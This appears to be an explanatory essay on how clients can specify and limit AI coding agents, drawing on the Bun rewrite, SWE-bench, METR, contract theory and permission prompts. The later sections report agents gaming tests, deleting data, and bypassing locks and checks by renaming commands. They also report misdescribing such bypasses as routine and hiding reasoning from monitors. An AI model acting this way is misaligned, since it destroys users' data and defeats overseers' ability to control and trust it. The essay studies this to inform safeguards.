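The old program served as the specification in two ways. First, one agent translated each file while two others looked for differences between the new code and the old. Second, Bun already had tests written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so they could check both versions. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

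Sumner still had several things to decide. He chose to copy the old design closely and postpone improvements so that his team could maintain the result. He also chose to translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the 11 days he mostly read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

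Even this unusually complete specification had gaps. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. In another, code that a feature needed was inside a check that Rust removes from released versions, so the feature broke for users even though it had worked for the developers.

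One test also required behavior that was wrong for the new program. It gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message, because the old version couldn't process such a file and the developers didn't want it to crash. The Rust version used less memory to handle the nesting and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. A person can see that this is an improvement, but an agent told only to make every test pass might have added an artificial limit on nesting.

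Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he had an incentive to present Claude favorably. But Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, has run on the new version since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, working in stages. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting). The old and new code ran together, and GitHub kept releasing new versions during the work. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says the result was 800,000 lines of Rust and that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

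Headlines credited the GitHub rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI usage, a story that *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) treats as partly hype. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. Microsoft moved another product from Python to Rust while customers were using it (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*). Companies are more likely to publicise rewrites that go well, so these cases can't show how often agents fail at them.

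They do show that agents can follow a very detailed specification cheaply. If the clinic wanted an exact copy of its sister clinic's booking system, it could expect similar help. But its own system has no old program to copy, because a receptionist takes bookings by telephone, and there is no set of 60,000 tests describing what she does.

### Writing a specification for the agent

Several companies now sell or give away tools for "spec-driven development", in which a written specification guides the agent. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit appeared in 2025. The user describes a feature in a few sentences, and the AI model expands them into a list of requirements. After the user corrects the list, the model writes a technical design and divides the work into small tasks, which the agent codes one at a time. The documents stay with the code, so another agent can read them months later.

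Suppose the clinic's manager types "Patients can book online". The model might write that the system holds a slot for ten minutes while the patient fills in the form, and that each patient may have at most two future bookings. The manager hadn't thought about either rule, but she can now change the second, because patients having a course of vaccinations need three bookings. Without the document, the agent would still have chosen some limit, and the clinic might have found out only when a patient complained.

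Critics say these tools bring back the waterfall, and the sequence of requirements, design, tasks and code does resemble it. François Zaninotto, a French software developer, titled a 2025 essay *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back*. That year, Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with sixteen acceptance criteria.

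The resemblance to waterfall matters less when the user specifies one feature at a time. In the clinic's waterfall project, eight months passed between the signed specification and the first booking. With an agent, the manager might approve the requirements in the morning, try the page in the afternoon, and change the requirements the next day, so the cycle is short even though it involves more paperwork. The criticism is much stronger if she spends two months approving documents for the whole system before anyone tries a page.

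Böckeler's example points to a different problem, which is that models write much faster than people can read carefully. The manager may approve sixteen criteria after reading five. The other eleven then look like the clinic's decisions, although the model made them up. An analyst writing the specification by hand at least had to spend some time thinking about each rule.

### Details that somebody forgot to mention

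An agent can ask about missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do so and how much it helps. They started with 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents. Each task gives the agent a real problem report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check the agent's solution.

The researchers had a model shorten each report, often removing code samples and error messages. They then compared the agent's work under three conditions: with the full report, with the short report and nobody to ask, and with the short report and a simulated user it could question. Another model played the user and answered only from the full report.

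Asking questions improved the performance of all six models tested, by as much as 74 percent over working from the short report alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its performance with the full report, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80 percent, and Llama 3.1 only 54 percent. The instructions in this part of the study required the models to ask, and they almost never did so unless told to.

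Only the two Claude Sonnet models could tell incomplete reports, which call for a question, from complete ones with good accuracy, 89 percent for the newer model and 84 percent for the older. The other models' errors matter because a client would probably not put up with dozens of unnecessary questions a day.

Some questions were much less useful than others. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and the weaker models often asked about that. DeepSeek-v2 solved 13 percent of tasks when it had this information and 5 percent when it didn't. Qwen 3 Coder, a stronger model, gained nothing from it because it searched the code again anyway. A clinic manager could say whether parents may book for their children, but not which files to change. *Asking What Matters* (2026) builds on this work by measuring which kinds of missing information affect an agent's success and using the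 results to train models to ask better questions.

These models are old, and the improvement from one Claude Sonnet to the next suggests that newer ones are better at asking questions and using the answers. However, the simulated user always had the complete report, which is a limit of the experiment that better models won't remove. Asking questions fills only the gaps where somebody already has the answer, such as the receptionist's rule about the interpreter's bus. Asking in January wouldn't have revealed that the doctors would want patients to give a reason for their visit.

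### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

Tests may not avoid this problem, even though a program either passes or fails them. Somebody has to write the tests, and the history of SWE-bench shows that this is difficult even for software that already exists.

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They found that 38 percent of the problem reports left out too much, and that 61 percent of the tasks had tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed every task with a serious fault, about 68 percent of the sample, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these tasks as their complete reports.

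Even those 500 tasks had many faults. In early 2026 OpenAI examined 138 that its models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required one particular way of writing the code, and others checked functions that the report never mentioned. The rate for the whole set was lower, because OpenAI had selected tasks that models failed. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16 percent of the 500 would have had unfair tests, although professionals had carefully reviewed them.

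Tests also accept solutions that don't work. In the 2025 study *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote additional tests for SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect solutions that had passed the original tests.

A program can also pass every test and still not be good enough to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI. METR reported in March 2026 that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after it allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their objections included badly written code and changes that broke other parts of the program. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to comments. A maintainer's standards are part of the requirements, but these tests didn't cover them.

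Agents can make this worse by trying only to pass the test. At one stage of the Bun rewrite, Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

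In 2025, METR found similar behaviour in o3, an OpenAI model, which gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, it was supposed to make a program faster but instead changed how the time was measured. In another set of mostly software tasks, METR found such behaviour in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see exactly how the first set was scored.

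Fixed-price vendors that are losing money have a similar temptation. Hiding some of the tests makes it harder for vendors and agents to act on that temptation, but hidden tests can cover only what somebody thought to check.

### What agents could do by November 2026

Agents have improved quickly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR summarises this progress as a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The curve can be written as

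*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the time an expert needs, *b* controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

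A client needs more than an even chance of success, so it can safely hand over only tasks shorter than the horizon. If *b* were 1, a value invented for illustration, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of under seven hours and 95 percent of the time on those of under an hour and a half. When the client can check the answer, though, it can run the agent again after a failure at little cost.

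Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier for code and mathematics than for choosing a research direction.

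The research group Epoch AI tried giving its own work to AI and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average in October 2026. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A careful researcher would have noticed the mistake, but no automatic test checked for it.

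By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already removed one job, making a basic chart, from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

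OpenAI's figures suggest that agents can fail even at tasks whose results can be checked. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training. But as Udinmwen points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they failed 75 percent of the time on complex code for running finished models. An engineer can measure whether such code is fast and gives the right output, so these failures probably come more from the difficulty of the work than from vague requirements.

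The hardest standard is whether a paying client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's. Human judges decide this in the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, including web applications but also much non-software work, such as architecture and video. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a success rate of 15.8 percent, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began.

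Agents' judgement will probably keep improving too, so the case against specifying in advance shouldn't depend on that judgement being poor. When the doctors disagree over whether patients may choose their doctor, even an agent with excellent judgement can only recommend an answer, and the doctors still have to agree to it.

### When code is cheap

Brooks argued in 1987 that deciding what to build was harder than expressing it in code. His point implies a limit on how much agents can speed up a project. If people spend a share *s* of the original effort on deciding, and agents make the rest *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

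1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. Suppose deciding takes up 20 percent of the clinic's project. If agents write and test the code ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. If they do it a hundred times faster, it goes only 4.8 times faster, and no agent can get it past 5.

In the Bun rewrite, *s* was close to zero. By Sumner's estimate, 11 days of his own work replaced about 750 days of engineers' work, a gain of nearly 70 times. That is possible only if decisions made up less than 1.5 percent of the original effort. The old program already specified nearly everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of work at the company, in which agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

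Cheap code also makes deciding easier, because the clinic can try several versions instead of imagining them. Suppose a rough booking page used to take 100 hours of programming and cost $10,000, and an agent can now produce one for $100. The six doctors and the receptionist each need two hours to try a page properly, which costs the clinic $1,400 at $100 an hour.

| Three trial versions | Programmers | AI agent |
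|---|---:|---:|
| Making the pages | $30,000 | $300 |
| Staff time to try them | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| **Total** | **$34,200** | **$4,500** |
| Staff time as a share of the total | 12% | 93% |

Both answers to the question about cheap code are partly right. The clinic has less need for a document that describes the page in advance, because three trial pages now cost far less than two months of an analyst's time. But almost all the money it still spends goes toward finding out what it wants. A tenth version would add $1,400 in staff time, the clinic might learn very little from it, and the doctors would soon stop testing the pages carefully.

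The staff can also judge only what they see during the trial. They will notice a confusing page, but probably not that the system sends a sixteen-year-old's reminder to her mother. An agent could check far more combinations of features overnight than an analyst could by hand, and might find forty that look doubtful. At five minutes each, the doctors would need a little over three hours to decide what the system should do, and they might want to ask a lawyer before deciding about the sixteen-year-old's reminder.

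## How to limit an AI agent's work when its result cannot be specified

A clinic that can't describe the booking system it wants may conclude that it has to give an AI agent a free hand. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Nobody can fully specify valuable software work in advance.
2. If nobody can specify the work, nobody can set bounds on it.
3. Anyone who wants useful work from a coding agent must therefore give it open-ended work.

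The opening claim, that the result cannot be specified, is true of much new software, but not of rewrites such as Bun's, where the old program served as the specification. "Open-ended" can mean that nobody has described the result, or that nobody has limited what the agent may spend, touch or attempt. The argument is weak because it shows only the first and concludes that the second must follow.

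### Clients already limit work they can't specify

Time-and-materials contracts can limit the work without specifying the result. Even if the clinic has only a rough idea of what the finished page will look like, it can hire a vendor at $100 an hour, put a ceiling on the bill, name the two programmers, give them a copy of the booking data without patients' names, and keep the right to stop at the end of any week.

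Some of these limits are easier to write than a specification because they cover things nobody foresaw. The vendor won't build a feature that the clinic forgets to specify, but if the clinic forgets to mention the payroll in a list of what the programmers may open, the payroll stays closed to them, as the clinic would have wanted. However, the programmers will sometimes need something that isn't on the list and have to ask.

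The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar case about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to build many services, each performing a particular task, rather than the single agent people commonly pictured, which would pursue a goal by any means available. He pointed out that ordinary development projects already have bounds on their purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. For example, software for a self-driving car drives particular cars, usually on particular streets.

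Machine translation was his best example. Nobody has formally defined translation, and translation systems learn from texts about everything. They still only translate, because their training data, the scoring of their output and the limits on their computing power keep them to that task.

Drexler's translation example is good evidence that a task can have bounds without a formal specification, but it is less reassuring about coding agents. A translation system produces text, while a coding agent runs commands that change files and databases. Developers also trained translation systems for one job, whereas people now use the same general model for tax questions and patient databases. The bounds on a coding agent therefore have to come from the user's instructions and the software around the model. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation.

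### Five limits on one task

A clinic's booking page takes twenty seconds to show the free slots, and the manager tells an agent to make it faster. She doesn't know what causes the delay or what the fix would look like, but she can set five kinds of limits on the agent's work.

| Limit on | What the manager might set | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The page shows free slots within two seconds in 95 of 100 trials, and two patients can never book the same slot | How the agent achieves this, and everything the trials don't measure |
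| Resources | At most $200 of AI usage | What the agent does with the $200 |
| Time | Stop after four hours | What the agent does in those hours |
| Permissions | Change the page's code on a test copy, read the old records system without writing to it, and release nothing to patients | Whether the code is any good |
| Goal | Shorten the wait for patients who are booking, and report any other problem without fixing it | How the agent interprets these words |

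The agent might discover that searches run faster if it deletes ten years of old appointments. Deleting them could take ten minutes and cost $3, so the limits on money and time wouldn't prevent it, and the page would pass the speed trial. The goal prohibits the deletion, and the permissions make it impossible as long as the agent can't change them.

The agent might also copy the list of free slots once an hour and show patients the copy. The page would load quickly, but two patients could book the same slot. The permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would have changed only code it was allowed to change. The rule against double booking would help if somebody tested whether the page followed it.

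A spending limit therefore protects the clinic's budget much better than it protects the clinic from other damage. A human contractor's fee is often a large part of what the client could lose, but an agent's fee may be $3 for a job that destroys ten years of records.

The manager's result limit is also far from a specification. She wrote down two things she could check and left open the page's layout, its wording and the cause of the delay. A result can therefore have some limits even when nobody can specify it in full.

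*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes a way to write such limits so that software can enforce them. The agent must stay within a budget and reach a quality threshold, and a violation ends the run automatically. The scheme borrows from computer systems that have to meet deadlines, where breaking a hard limit stops the program and breaking a soft one only makes it do less. The clinic would need to consider whether its $200 budget should be a hard limit, which could stop the agent with the page half rewritten. Having the agent work on a test copy would keep the unfinished page from going live.

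### What human contracts leave unsaid

Human contractors work under many limits that aren't written in their contracts, so their good behaviour under a loose contract may be a poor guide to what an AI agent will do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over.

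A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because if she broke it she could have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten duties like this implied terms. Courts and customs supply them, and both sides know this when they sign, so they can risk leaving gaps in the contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought the gaps were unavoidable for AI too, for much the same reasons as in contracts. Designers can't think of everything, and writing down what they do think of costs money. Nobody knows how to train an AI to do some of the things they want. They may also prefer to wait until they know more, as the clinic does when it leaves its vaccination appointments undecided. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose designers would have to score every possible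 answer to every possible input.

Adding "don't break vases" to the reward wouldn't solve the problem. The boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, and then nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that an AI system would need to predict what the people around it would condemn, and count that predicted condemnation against an action when choosing what to do.

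AI systems have become much better at predicting what people would approve of. Drexler expected them to learn this from news, fiction and law, and today's language models have been trained on a great deal of all three. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, concludes that they are superb at reconstructing what the parties to a human contract left out. If the clinic's manager asked an agent whether it should delete ten years of appointments to speed up a page, the agent would almost certainly advise against it.

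It is less certain whether agents act on what they know. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language, then broke them when that was convenient. Forbidding breaches, or telling the agents they would deal with the other side again, reduced the cheating but often destroyed much of the deal's value. The researchers concluded that agents would need real institutional penalties. However, their agents were bargaining for themselves, and a coding agent has no such stake in the clinic's page.

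Penalties are also hard to apply to an agent. *Agent Contracts* points out that most agents exist for a single task, so nobody can punish one afterwards. The company that makes the model has a reputation, and by Banerjee and Duflo's reasoning it has far more future business to lose than a small vendor. This gives it a strong motive to train careful models, but it still doesn't know that this particular clinic needs its old appointments for a dispute with an insurer.

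Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also drew a lesson from the economics of pay. Teachers whose salary depends on test scores will spend less time on whatever the tests don't measure, so a school may do better to pay them a fixed salary. Likewise, an agent told to make the page "as fast as possible" can always gain another tenth of a second by sacrificing something nobody is measuring. If the target is a two-second load time, the agent can stop when it reaches it.

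Human contractors are also slow, which protects their clients. A programmer who misunderstands the manager on Monday has wasted one day by Tuesday's meeting. Sumner's agents, by contrast, rewrote Bun's half a million lines in 11 days. At an illustrative rate of 400 lines an hour, one person would need nearly eight months to read that much code. The clinic could have other agents review the work, as Sumner did, but it has no tests like Bun's, and a second agent may also lack the information about the insurer.

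### Agents that do more than their users asked

Several research groups have measured how often coding agents exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to trick them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 runs of four products across 500 test scenarios. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the passwords.

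On Claude Code, agents exceeded their authority in 17.1 percent of runs when the request didn't specify what they were allowed to do. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added a paragraph specifying what was allowed. They consider such a paragraph a flaw in a test, because an agent can follow the text without using judgement. The result is good news for the clinic's manager, because one paragraph may prevent a lot of trouble.

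The product mattered more than the model inside it. OpenHands, which stops and asks the user before continuing, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 percent, while the three more permissive products ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 percent. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product that ran it. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would go further than a cautious one, so these figures aren't estimates for everyday work. Ordinary tests of coding ability miss the problem. *SNARE* (2026), a study with 10,000 runs, points out that they count a run as a success if the agent finishes the task, whatever else it did.

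In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) wanted tests that models wouldn't recognise as tests, so they cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had an AI model continue each one by playing both the user and the computer. They tried three situations on each of three models: Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Situation | What counted as overreach | Times it happened in 100 sessions |
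|---|---|---:|
| The user only asks questions, such as why something is slow | Changing any file | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's password fails and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's password | 1 to 6 |
| The file the agent needs to change is read-only | Unlocking the file or getting around the lock | 87 to 94 |

The clinic's manager might well ask why the booking page is slow before deciding whether to do anything about it. In up to a third of such sessions, the agent would have started changing files. However, a person who checked a sample found that many of the flagged edits were trivial, affecting only comments or documentation.

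The result for locked files may be less alarming than it looks, because a lock can be a fault as well as a prohibition, and a helpful colleague might also clear it. Lim and Neo therefore reran those sessions with a written rule against changing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it called the rule a hard constraint and then reasoned, "I need to work around it."

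A safeguard that the agent can remove is only another instruction. In one of the sessions without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra found that someone had deliberately protected a file. It then removed the protection and described this to the user as a routine repair. If the clinic wants to be sure that an agent can't alter the old records system, it should give the agent an account without permission to do so. A note or a read-only label is weaker because it depends on how the agent interprets it.

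About seven in ten sessions received the lowest possible score for overreach. Lim and Neo's results also come from a simulated computer, so no real file was at risk.

AI companies have found similar behaviour in their own offices. Lim and Neo cite a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to keep a job running, copied access credentials to another machine to restart the job. When a check blocked a command, Claude Mythos 5 got past it by giving the command another name. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety, that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

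The next model, GPT-6 Astra, reversed this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. More capable models therefore don't always overreach more. But Astra was also less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which monitors read, so some of its misbehaviour may be harder to catch.

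Customers have lost data to AI agents. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. In 2026, an agent running in Cursor, a code editor, erased the live database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup on the same storage volume. A spending cap would hardly have helped in either case, but a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have helped PocketOS a great deal.

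### Paying for an agent's work

AI companies mostly charge for use, either through a subscription or by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. Paying by the token closely resembles a time-and-materials contract, in that the client pays for any overrun.

A vendor could instead use an agent and charge the clinic for the result, as Indian vendors increasingly do for office work. The clinic then can't see which model the vendor used or how many tokens it bought. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses this problem, assuming that each extra token improves the answer by less than the one before.

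A simple curve with that shape, using invented numbers, shows what can go wrong. Let the chance of success be

*q* = 1 − e<sup>−*n*/50</sup>,

where *n* is the number of dollars spent on tokens. If the vendor receives a payment of *B* for a success, its expected profit is *Bq* − *n*, which is highest when *n* = 50 ln(*B*/50). With a payment of $200, the vendor spends $69 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If a faster page is worth $1,000 to the clinic, the best amount to spend would be $150, for a 95 percent chance. The vendor stops too early because it receives only a fifth of what success is worth.

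If the clinic pays for the tokens plus a margin, the vendor has the opposite incentive, because it profits from every token, including those beyond $150 that cost the clinic more than they are worth.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* works out the best payment for the client and tests the theory on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, which have known answers. It leaves tasks without known answers to future studies. Payment by result therefore has the same weakness with agents as with human vendors. Both sides must be able to recognise success, which is difficult if the clinic doesn't yet know what it wants.

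### Asking permission

Many coding tools have relied on permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Because the user can refuse any action, these prompts should be a strong protection if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence that people barely do. Users approved 97 percent of the prompts in Claude Code, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does little to prove that users weren't reading them.

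Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a general coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent caught the command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent caught it after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a clinic manager with real patient records. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from boredom, which affects managers too.

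Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, automatically checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. The check stopped 89 percent of the commands that the testers had seen. Inside Anthropic, it stopped one agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public website, and another that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to get full control of the account.

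The gap between 89 and 13.6 percent is too wide to attribute to salesmanship, even though Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

An agent that keeps trying is more likely to get a dangerous action past the check. One of Lim and Neo's sessions included six attempts to get around a lock. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11 percent chance of getting past the check, at least one of three would succeed about 30 percent of the time. To limit repeated attempts, Anthropic's tool goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can also set rules that the check may never override, such as a ban on sending data outside the company.

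Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests for single actions, which suggests that people pay more attention to plans. This makes sense because the clinic's manager can't judge a database command, but she can understand "I will copy the free slots once an hour" and ask what happens if two patients want the same one. Approving a plan lets her limit the goal with one careful decision instead of approving fifty actions carelessly.

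AI companies also impose limits that their customers didn't ask for. OpenAI monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The company has warned that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop long tasks, including harmless ones, and that users may have to review what the agent was doing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

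### Does competition loosen the limits?

Clients may choose not to limit agents even if they can. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push them toward that choice. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky's proposal that AI should work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person.

Approvals limit the gain from a faster agent, just as the clinic's own decisions limit the gain from cheap code. The faster the agent, the larger the share of the job's time a user saves by dropping approvals. Suppose the clinic's agent needs ten minutes of work and twenty approvals, each of which takes the manager a minute. Dropping the approvals cuts the job from 30 minutes to 10. If a newer agent can do the work in one minute, dropping them cuts the job from 21 minutes to one.

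Gwern also argued that a system that can act will be more intelligent than one that can't, because it can choose what to find out. An agent that can run the booking page and time each step will soon trace the delay to the old records system, while a system that can only give advice has to ask the manager to take the measurements. Gwern reasoned that because an agent can always choose to do nothing, it should never do worse than a system that only advises, as long as it has learned when to hold back. The experiments with locked files suggest that some agents haven't fully learned this.

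Both arguments are persuasive against making a person approve or carry out every step, but much weaker against the other limits in the manager's table. An agent on a test copy can run the page, time it and break it repeatedly without waiting for anyone. A $200 ceiling causes no delay until the agent reaches it. Competition should therefore weaken the limits that make an agent wait more than those that only restrict where it works and what it spends. Restricting access also has a drawback, since the best way to fix the delay might be to change the records system itself.

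Drexler expected a similar division, in which people would hand over decisions where speed is critical, such as financial trading, but keep the larger ones. His reason was that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. The decision about whether patients may choose their doctor, for example, can wait until the partners' next meeting.

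Users have loosened the limits that make agents wait. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers towards skipping those checks. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, though large organisations initially had to opt in.

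*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AI companies make their models act more independently because users want it and it is good business. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode propose about 25 percent more code changes. But those users chose auto mode, and they may already have been the busier programmers. More code changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

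Other evidence suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently, not just less. They interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. They may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

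In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. Claude made these estimates from limited information, and the study ended in early 2026, before auto mode became the default.

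Nobody has shown that competition causes any of this. Programmers may switch off permission prompts simply because the prompts are annoying, and would do so even in a company with no rivals. A researcher could test the role of competition by checking whether firms under more competitive pressure give their agents wider access, larger budgets and fewer prompts.

In the same sample, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and the people who attempt complex tasks may also trust agents most.
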